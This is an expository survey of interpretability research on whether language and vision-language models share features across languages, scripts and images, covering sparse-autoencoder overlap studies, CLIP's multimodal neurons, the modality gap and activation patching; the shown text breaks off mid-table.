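If two sets of vectors are arranged similarly enough, it may be possible to match them without knowing any of the pairs. Jha and colleagues did this for text in 2025 with vec2vec, which Zhou and colleagues describe as translating between different models' text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text) without paired examples. According to Koepke and colleagues, the method relies on cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back return to its starting point.

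This requirement is not enough on its own, because a translator that swapped DOG and CAT in both directions would also return every vector to its starting point. The overall arrangement of vectors has to be irregular enough to rule out such a swap, so vec2vec's success suggests that different text models share a fairly distinctive geometry. This result provides no evidence about pictures, since both sets of vectors come from text.

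A rotation can also make one model's vectors usable in another. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between an English and a German model, then copied rotated English activations into the German model while it completed a factual sentence. In most cases, this made the answer from the English sentence more probable. This is a lenient test, because an arbitrary change might raise an answer's probability about half the time.

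Murphy and Brostow tried the same between language models and image classifiers that had never received any text. For each word or image category, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases the corresponding output. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to the other's on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. In all 437 pairs of models, a direction from the language model shifted the classifier's output towards the right category, and directions from the classifier had the same effect in the language model. The effects were 23 per cent as large as those of the receiving model's own directions in the classifiers, and 20 per cent in the language models. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was not specific to a single category.

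The classifiers had learned from pictures that people had sorted into categories, which may explain some of the match. The method failed for image models trained without such labels, even though their activations resembled those of language models. These image models don't output categories, so the researchers had to add a classifier to them. Still, the failure suggests that two models can arrange items similarly even when corresponding directions have different effects.

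If all the distances in two spaces match exactly, a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a shift, will turn one space into the other. A close match suggests that an approximate mapping of this kind exists, but shared neighbours do not guarantee even an approximate one. In the experiments with rotated activations, the researchers found the rotation and applied it themselves, and nothing yet shows that a model applies such a mapping on its own. English and French could have the same geometry within a model, as English and Spanish nearly do in the hippocampus, and the model could still process each language with a separate mechanism.

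## Features in language models that respond across languages and scripts

Representations of two languages can have similar geometry without sharing units. To look for shared units, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that are active for a sentence, then check how many are also active for its translation.

### Counting shared features

Suppose two sentences each activate n features and share s of them. Together they activate 2n − s different features, so their overlap score (shared features divided by those active for either sentence) is J = s / (2n − s). Solving for s gives s = 2nJ / (1 + J). With 100 active features per sentence, a score of 0.58 means that the sentences share about 73, and 0.28 means that they share about 44. The percentage of shared features is therefore higher than the score, especially for unrelated sentences.

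The two sentences may also activate different numbers of features. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a study of a model built for more than 70 languages, found that the average number of active features per token differed about 2.4-fold between languages. If a sentence activates 100 features and its translation activates 240, the score cannot exceed 100/240, or 0.42, even if all 100 are among the 240.

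### One language in two scripts

For the Serbian study, Karne used 30 triplets. Each contained a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives the average scores over all five models and the number of features two sentences would share if each had 100.

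| Sentences compared | Overlap score | Shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 | 73 |
| Paraphrases, one script | 0.54 | 70 |
| Paraphrases, two scripts | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated, two scripts | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated, Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32 |

Changing the script reduced the overlap slightly less than changing the wording did, and Karne concluded that the features reflect meaning more than spelling. Among the individual models, however, this depended on model size.

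| Parameters | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrases, one script | Unrelated, two scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing a sentence's script lowered the score more than paraphrasing it did, and the same sentence in two scripts scored only 0.08 higher than unrelated sentences. In the largest model, the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.44 higher than unrelated sentences.

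A high score across scripts is also weaker evidence about meaning than it seems, because converting Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic keeps every word. A feature that responded to one Serbian word in either script would raise the score even if it didn't respond to an English synonym or a paraphrase. The score of 0.47 for paraphrases in different scripts is better evidence, although paraphrases usually share some words too.

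The sample was small, with only 30 sets of short sentences, which Karne translated with Google Translate and checked with a language model. All the models processed the same sets, so testing more models did not add independent sentences.

Another possible problem is punctuation. Karne read the activation at the last token only, and did not say whether the sentences ended in full stops. If they did, the last token was the same in both scripts, and any feature that responds to a full stop would have counted as shared, even between unrelated sentences. If 30 of every 100 active features responded only to the full stop, then without them the same sentence in two scripts would share 43 of 70 features, for a score of 0.44, and unrelated sentences would share 14 of 70, for a score of 0.11. A common full stop could therefore raise all the scores, but it could not explain the difference between 0.58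 and 0.28.

The study also included no causal test, so the shared features might have little effect on what the models write.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger follow-up, used 300 professionally translated sentences, added Russian, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. In the largest Gemma model, the same Serbian sentence in two scripts scored 0.73, English paraphrases scored 0.63, and translations between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, scored 0.50. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording, scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. With about 22 active features per text, that is roughly 13 shared features instead of 5. The quoted examples end in full stops, so some of the shared features may still be responding to punctuation. In one of Meta's Llama models, the average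 score across scripts was lower, at 0.48.

Karne then selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". A language model had written these labels after reading the texts that activated each feature most. If a feature tracks its labelled concept, it should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often the features failed to respond at an early layer and a late layer of the 62-layer model.

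| Layer | English paraphrase (%) | Russian original (%) | Serbian, Latin (%) | Serbian, Cyrillic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The higher rates for Serbian are partly due to the selection, since every feature had already responded in English and Russian. The selection does not explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts at layer 53. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of these forms in the training data, and Karne suggests that features respond less reliably to forms the model has seen less often.

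Some failures may come from the labels. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had responded in English and Russian to something its label did not cover. The model may also still have a concept when a feature is missing, because a more general feature may respond instead.

### Translated paragraphs

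Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested more distant languages in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), published on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers used paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They extracted features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the computations of a model's layers. For each layer, they compared the features active anywhere in a paragraph with those active anywhere in its translation. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

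Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language, and those in the middle layers were much less so. This makes sense if the early layers work out what the words mean and the late layers choose words in the output language. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially large between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. Each model has its own dictionary, which might explain some of the difference, but Karne's results for the Gemma models also show more overlap in larger models.

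A feature can be active without having much influence on the answer. Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of the computation for all three.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in the September *Circuits Updates* that the overlap between the features active in a text and in its translation increases with the length of the text. One possible reason is that irrelevant features accumulate. A feature that responds to a random 1 per cent of tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of being active somewhere in a text of 10 tokens, but a 95 per cent chance in a text of 300. Long texts would then share many features whatever they were about. The other possibility is that the model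 understands a text better after reading more of it, and therefore represents it more similarly across languages.

To choose between these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so accumulation should affect both equally, but the last sentences overlapped more with their translations. Features that mark a late position in a text do not seem to explain this difference, because they would also make unrelated last sentences overlap more than unrelated first sentences, and the unrelated last sentences overlapped less.

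Both results support the idea that context makes the representation of a sentence fuller and more specific. Jermyn and Gurnee describe this work as preliminary. They compared sentences of equal length and showed that context increases overlap, but they did not rule out that accumulation also contributes when whole texts get longer.

### Grammar across 23 languages

Overlap scores usually count every active feature. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) counted only features that helped identify a particular grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

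For each property and language, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the middle layer, estimated how strongly each feature influenced the probe's output, and kept the top 32. For some properties, the overlap between two languages reached 50 per cent of the distinct features in their combined sets, or about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. By comparison, the features for different properties, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 14 per cent on average. The two models gave similar results, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training.

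Removing all the features that were influential in at least two languages reduced the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's output. While Llama translated sentences, they set one feature to a very high or low value, for example to turn the present tense into the past. This often worked in several languages and usually left other grammatical properties unchanged. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had much less influence on the model's output.

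The dictionaries may overstate how much is shared across languages. The researchers trained them mostly on English text, so they may lack features that appear only in another language, such as Turkish. The researchers did check that the dictionaries could reconstruct activations for other languages well. Grammar is also not quite the same as meaning, since the gender of a German noun often gives no information about the world, whereas plural number and past tense do.

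Language models may also have shared features for informal style. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found features for informal language that recur across languages and point in more similar directions than randomly chosen features do.

### The same problem in six languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether shared features are interchangeable. They ran five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems.

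They trained two dictionaries for each layer they studied, both of which represented each token with 128 active features. One was an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the other, which they call geometry-invariant, was also trained to give similar features to solutions of the same problem in every language. Because this training directly rewards similarity, more overlap in the second dictionary would not by itself show anything new about the model.

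The researchers therefore ran a model on its solution in one language and replaced the values of the shared features with their values from another language. If the features have the same function in both languages, this should hardly change the model's next-token predictions. The last column shows the number of layers at which replacing the geometry-invariant dictionary's features disrupted predictions less, per shared feature, than replacing the ordinary dictionary's features.

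| Model | Shared features, ordinary (%) | Shared features, geometry-invariant (%) | Layers with less disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62 | 16–67 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51 | 24–69 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6 | 1–17 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96 | 85–94 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17 | 9–39 | 7 of 20 |

The new dictionaries raised the CKA similarity between languages at nearly every layer of all five models, but the shared features became consistently more interchangeable only in the two Qwen models. A higher CKA score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the features in the same way.

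Gemma shared about 90 per cent of its features even between solutions to different problems, so its figures are weaker evidence for shared reasoning than they appear. Some of the features that models shared most consistently reveal little about how a model solved a problem, because they respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence or to the verb introducing the answer.

Gemma-3-4B was also one of the models in Karne's Serbian study, where unrelated Serbian and English sentences had an overlap score of only 0.17. Sharing 90 per cent of features corresponds to a score of about 0.82. The two studies used different texts and different dictionaries. Bogdanov and Huang used solutions to school problems, which resemble one another, and trained their dictionaries only on such solutions. The amount of sharing researchers find in a model can evidently depend heavily on both the texts and the dictionaries.

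There are similar reasons for caution about Llama's low figures. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, so the texts were not translations of one another. Bogdanov and Huang compared tokens at the same distance from the end of each solution, but the solutions may have been at different steps at that point. Llama also solved few problems in all six languages, which left less data for training its dictionaries.

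### Features for one language or script

Models also have features that indicate which language a text is in. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French, and others to the beginning of a Chinese document. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a small set of language features in the final layers helps determine the output language. The models in that study also had representations shared across languages, even when no single language dominated their training.

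*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict Karne's conclusion. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues converted text in several languages into Latin letters and looked for features associated with each language. In Gemma-2-2B, the features for the converted text overlapped little with those for the original script, and hardly at all with those for English.

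Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, including features for its content, while Verma and colleagues counted only features that distinguish one language from others. Most of a model's language features could change when the script changes while its features for DOG stay the same. Karne also points out that most languages with non-Latin scripts, unlike Serbian, rarely appear in Latin letters in a model's training data.

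Some features may appear language-specific only because of the method, either through feature splitting or through the penalty that limits how many features are active. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies language change with a dictionary trained on several languages at once, notes that this penalty can suppress a shared feature in one language but not in another.

### How much depends on the dictionary

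Even the same model and training data do not determine a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. By this measure, 30 per cent of features matched for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, and 42 per cent matched for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Larger autoencoders had a smaller share of matching features, and many of the unmatched features still had a clear interpretation.

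Whether "dog" and "chien" share a feature could depend on the dictionary, even if the model stays the same. One dictionary might have a single feature for DOG in any language, while another has a separate feature for each word. Karne found the same order of scores with a much larger dictionary and with one that allowed more active features, but the scores changed. These checks did not include retraining a dictionary from new starting values.

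Thresholds also affect overlap scores, because each feature is counted as either active or inactive. In Karne's follow-up, each feature had its own threshold, and the median at layer 31 was 339. If a feature with that threshold reached 345 for a sentence in Latin script and 335 for the Cyrillic version, it would count as a complete mismatch. This may happen fairly often, since about 12 per cent of active features were within 10 per cent of their thresholds.

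Frequently active features have the opposite effect and make texts look more alike. In the smallest Gemma model, unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script scored 0.48, the score two sentences would get if each had 100 active features and they shared 65. A baseline corrects for this on average but does not identify which of the remaining features represent meaning. In Karne's follow-up, a third of the labels for features active in both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase did not clearly describe content. Most of those labels described spelling, formatting or particular tokens.

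The features that differ between dictionaries may be the less important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which reappear after retraining carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface forms and individually have little effect. An overlap score weights all features equally, so the unstable ones could make two languages look less alike than they are in the features that carry most of the information.

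## Features that respond to both images and text

Some neurons and features respond to both a photograph of something and its name, but researchers disagree about how common they are. The first well-known examples in an artificial network came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021.

### Neurons in CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two together on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. In each training step, the model compares every image in a batch with every text. If s_ij is the similarity between the vectors for image i and text j, the model's probability that text j belongs to image i is

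p_ij = exp(s_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / T)

where T is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Training raises p_ii, the probability of the correct text, and does the same for each text's correct image. This is contrastive training. A photograph of a dog ends up more similar to "a photo of a dog" than to the other captions.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons in the image encoder. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to the concept cells that respond to a person's face and written name. By contrast, a face neuron in an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

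All the "text" in these tests was pictures of writing, because the image encoder accepts only images. The neurons are therefore evidence that photographs and printed words share units within that encoder, but not that CLIP's image and text encoders share any. The researchers considered a match between the two encoders less interesting because the training explicitly rewards it.

Like concept cells, these neurons rarely respond to only one person. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees, and labelled them by hand. More than 90 per cent of the images that raised its activation by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated it less strongly. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated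 one. The same seems to be true of some places. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often identify photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

### Mistaking a label for an object

HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) reports that CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a label saying "iPod" on it. In another test, they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

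If a neuron responds the same way to an object and its name, its activity alone doesn't show which one is in the picture. OpenAI found a neuron in CLIP that responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers activated it by adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. To avoid such errors, a model must have and use other units that distinguish words from objects. CLIP has neurons that respond to typography, so its mistakes don't mean that it has lost all information about whether an image contains writing.

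The apple is weaker evidence for a shared unit than the piggy bank, because separate units for the word and the object could both have raised the score for "iPod". CLIP may also have learned to rely on labels during training, because captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words helps find the right caption.

### Text features that respond to pictures

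In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that some features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, responded to both text and images. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, one of which responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge.

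The autoencoders learned only from activations produced by text, so they could not have combined a direction for pictures of the bridge with a separate direction for its name. The photographs must have activated a direction that the model already used for text. However, Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so its training may have taught it to represent pictures this way.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature was specific to the bridge by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it, from 0 (unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (exactly described by the label). The label fitted the text well when activation was strong, but often did not when it was weak. The researchers also gave the original model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example, this feature had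 the highest average activation. When they fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The images received less systematic testing. The researchers showed examples that activated the feature to different degrees, but the 1,000 ratings covered only text.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online post, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. By the study's own ratings, most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimates by eye from a graph that the label fits less than 10 per cent of activations, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". A reply to the post argues that strong activations should count for more because removing them does more damage to the model's predictions. It suggests measuring the label's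 fit by dividing the total activation on relevant text by the total activation on all text.

Templeton and colleagues also consider strong activations more important for the model's behaviour. They suggest that an activation may be weak because the model is less confident that the concept is present, because the text concerns something related, such as another San Francisco landmark, or because the autoencoder separated the features imperfectly. A photograph is therefore good evidence that pictures and words share a feature only if it activates the feature strongly.

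Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the complication that Claude had trained on images. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model trained on text, and trained only a linear map between them. Because Gemma did not change, any of its features that responded to pictures must have come from text, and they could use existing autoencoders for Gemma to find where in the model those features responded.

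At each layer, the researchers measured how accurately the text features could reconstruct the activations for image patches, and how many features this took. For a third measure, they took the three features that each image activated most strongly, excluding features active for more than 5 per cent of images because these might match almost anything. They then asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three matched something in the image. By around layer 18 of 26, reconstruction had become more accurate and used fewer features, and more of the descriptions fitted the image. All three measures then levelled off.

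Pictures therefore seem to activate recognisable text features only in the later layers of this model. One possible reason is that early layers mostly process individual words and spelling, which a patch of a photograph does not have. The layer may differ in models whose language model is also trained on images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) ran a preliminary test on one such model, LLaVA 1.5, and found that the top 1 per cent of features for images and for text about the same category overlapped for most of the categories examined. None of these experiments used speech, so they do not show whether the spoken word "dog" would activate the same features.

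### The modality gap

CLIP and similar models represent images and text as vectors in a single space, but the image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues (2022) described these regions as two cones. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, the vectors for two images or two texts were on average more similar than those for an image and a text.

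It may seem odd that training a model to match images with captions leaves them apart. But the training only requires that an image be more similar to its own caption than to other captions. Suppose that the vector for image i is c_i + m and the vector for text j is c_j + n. The c terms represent the content, m is the same for all images and n is the same for all texts. If m and n are perpendicular to the content, then

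s_ij = c_i · c_j + m · n

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels out of the formula for p_ij. The model can match images with captions equally well whatever the size of the gap.

The earlier example with two animals shows the same thing if the English words become captions and the French words become photographs. The caption "dog" is (2, 0, 1), the caption "cat" is (0, 2, 1) and a photograph of a dog is (2, 0, 5). The dog caption is closer to the cat caption than to the photograph. But the photograph's dot product is 9 with the dog caption and 5 with the cat caption, so the model still chooses the right caption. The third coordinate doesn't affect the choice because it adds 5 to both scores.

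### Image-only and text-only features

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output vectors of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, using photographs and captions from the standard COCO dataset. They gave each feature a modality score, which is its average activation for images divided by the sum of its average activations for images and text. A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only text does, and 0.5 means both activate it equally.

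Most scores were close to 0 or 1. The features that responded to both images and text accounted for very little of the total activation. This result did not depend much on the autoencoder's random starting values. Five dictionaries trained on the same model had an average similarity of 0.16, but the similarity was 0.92 for the 512 most active of their 4,096 features, which carried about 99 per cent of the activation. The most active features also stayed similar when the proportion of images in the training data rose from one in six to five in six.

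Papadimitriou and colleagues then used the direction of each feature to classify vectors as images or text. If a feature represents only something about images, its direction should separate images from text. Some of the most active features did this very accurately, but many others did little better than chance, even though each was active almost exclusively for one modality.

This happens because an autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the cutoff is 0.30, and a DOG feature scores 0.35 for photographs of dogs, 0.25 for captions about dogs and about zero for everything else. After the cutoff, it will look like an image-only feature. But its direction separates images from text poorly, because most images and most texts score about zero on it.

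Image-only and text-only features can also correspond to one another. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score, which is high if two features are often active for an image and its caption and point in similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards had links to a group of text features for related descriptions.

### The iso-energy assumption

In February 2026, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, proposed a way to find shared features that ordinary autoencoders miss. They assume that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy in both, where energy is the average squared activation. If z_k is the activation of feature k, the iso-energy assumption is that

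average of z_k² over images = average of z_k² over texts

Suppose a DOG feature has an activation of 2 for one image in ten and zero for the others. Its energy for images is 2²/10, or 0.4. If its energy for texts is also 0.4, the feature satisfies the assumption. A feature for badly cropped photographs might also have an energy of 0.4 for images, but zero for texts. Squaring gives strong activations more weight. A feature with an activation of 0.2 for every image has the same average activation as the DOG feature, but an energy of only 0.04.

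Equal energy does not prove that a feature has the same meaning in both modalities. A feature that responded to dogs in photographs and to pizza in captions could have equal energy in both if the two were equally common. A feature that responded to the sky in both could have unequal energy, because many photographs show the sky but their captions may seldom mention it.

Besides requiring equal energy, Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small training reward for giving an image and its caption similar feature activations. This makes a feature for dogs in photographs unlikely to respond to pizza in captions. But because the training encourages the autoencoder to produce shared features, finding more of them is not enough to show that the model has them.

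To check for this, the researchers created artificial data whose true features they knew. The distance in the table measures how far the learned features were from the true ones. The accuracy measures how well the autoencoder recovered which features were in use.

| True shared features | Autoencoder | Distance (lower is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction in both modalities | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
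| Same direction in both modalities | With added reward | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different directions | Either | about 0.19 | about 0.82 |

When the true features had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder mostly failed to find them. The new one, trained with the added reward, did better but was still far from perfect. When the directions differed, the reward made no difference, so it did not seem to create shared features that were absent from the data.

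The researchers then trained both kinds of autoencoder on six models, using a million vectors for each. The first two columns of results show how much shared features contribute to the similarity between images and their captions, divided by how much single-modality features contribute. The last two show the drop in recall (success at finding the right match) after the researchers removed the single-modality features.

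| Model | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, with reward | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The reward increased the ratio in every model, by a factor of 1.6 to 13, and hardly affected how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors. Shared features then contributed more than single-modality ones in all six models, up from four with the ordinary autoencoder. In most of the models, the single-modality features were almost unnecessary for matching images with captions, but removing them from the smaller CLIP model still lowered its recall by 0.125.

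Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the modality gap to these single-modality features. A few of them have very high energy and act much like the constants m and n. Others carry information that only one modality has, such as cropping faults in images. When the researchers removed all of these features, the image and text vectors occupied nearly the same region. Shifting the vectors so that the image average and text average matched, as Liang and colleagues had done, left the two groups separate. Subtracting each language's average can fail for a similar reason.

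Removing these features also helps when researchers add a text vector to an image vector. For example, adding the vector for "is not red but blue" to that of a photograph of a ruby should produce a vector similar to that of a sapphire. The full text vector also contains text-only information, which moves the result away from the region where image vectors lie. Using only the shared features kept the result closer to that region in all six models.

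All these results describe the autoencoders' reconstructions, which leave out part of the original vectors. They also cover only models with separate encoders for images and text, so language models that accept images may work differently.

### Counting shared features in language models

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (June 2026), Lanza, Lee and Wermter looked for shared features in LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images. They examined 5,000 features from an existing dictionary. For each feature, a larger model received the five images and the five texts that activated it most, and tried to describe what each set had in common. If a feature had both a visual and a textual description, the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were, using the text encoders of CLIP and another model, ALIGN. They called the feature multimodal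 if both similarity scores were above 0.8.

The researchers classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as multimodal. The last number depends heavily on the threshold. Of 249 features tested at different thresholds, 223 counted as multimodal at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. The larger model also received the accompanying question and answer when it described the images, and the images when it described the text, which could make its descriptions too similar.

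Descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples can also be wrong. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found a feature that such a method described as a bird on a branch among blossoms. The feature seems to represent the branches, but its strongest examples happened to include birds. The researchers instead added a feature to the image encoder's activations for a blank white image and asked the language model to describe the image. For this feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. This tests more directly what a visual feature leads the model to say. On most measures, the descriptions were less accurate than those based on images, and combining the two methods worked best.

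In July 2026, Liao, Yang and Wei tried to improve the visual features themselves (*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*). An ordinary autoencoder treats each image patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also respond to some of the grass. Liao and colleagues grouped patches into regions if they were close together and linked by the model's attention, then trained an autoencoder to use the same features throughout a region and different features for different regions.

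They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another language model that accepts images. They measured the overlap between the patches that activated a feature and the region showing the matching object, calculated in the same way as the overlap score for features. At layer 15, this overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. To compare modalities, they had language models summarise the images and the texts that activated each feature and judge whether the summaries agreed. This consistency score improved by about 3 per cent on average. The gain is small, but it is less likely to be a direct product of the method than the shared features in Dhimoïla's experiment, because the training had not rewarded agreement between images and text.

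### Split dictionaries and split models

If a dictionary contains mostly image-only and text-only features, the model may lack shared concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to find them. For the final vectors of CLIP and similar models, the first explanation cannot be entirely right. Suppose that an autoencoder writes an image as a sum of features with directions d_i and strengths a_i, and a text as a sum with directions d_j and strengths b_j. Leaving aside reconstruction errors, their similarity is

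s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_i · d_j)

If every image feature were perpendicular to every text feature, this sum would be zero for all pairs, and CLIP could not tell a correct caption from a wrong one. It can, so at least some image features must point in directions similar to those of text features. The model can therefore have a component shared by images and text even if every feature in the dictionary responds to only one of them. The bridge score measures the terms of this sum.

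How sharply a dictionary appears to divide into shared and single-modality features also depends on the autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained five ordinary kinds on the same CLIP model, and the ratio of shared to single-modality contributions ranged from 0.33 to 1.98. With two of these, removing the single-modality features reduced recall by only 0.05, less than with the new method. Autoencoders without the added reward can therefore also find shared features that are sufficient for most of the matching.

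Some of the split is probably real, because images and text contain different information. The retrieval test also probably doesn't detect every way a model uses single-modality features. Matching an image with a caption requires only the information they share, but comparing two photographs might depend on details that no caption mentions.

The argument from similarity does not apply to language models that accept images, such as LLaVA-NeXT. Their training rewards correct answers and does not require a picture and its description to have similar vectors. Such a model could use separate features to answer questions about a photograph of a dog and questions about a sentence describing one. Venhoff's experiment shows that pictures can activate features learned from text, but the researchers did not alter those features to see whether the model's answers depended on them.

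## Interventions that change the concept or the language separately

A feature can respond to both "dog" and "chien" without helping the model answer a question about either. Later layers might not use it, and might instead produce the French answer from features that respond only to French. To test whether the model uses the shared feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes as expected.

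Activation patching can change the concept or the language separately, using two runs of the same model. Researchers save an activation while the model processes a source prompt, then write it over the activation at the same layer while the model processes a target prompt, and let that run continue. Suppose the source prompt is about a book and the target prompt is about a lemon. If the second run outputs a word for "book", the copied activation must have carried the concept in a form that later layers could use.

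### BOOK in a prompt about LEMON

Dumas and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, in a study posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. Each prompt gave five sample translations and then a word to translate. In their main example, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for BOOK, and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for LEMON. They copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt to the last token of the target prompt, one layer at a time. The table shows the pattern across 200 pairs of prompts.

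| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese |
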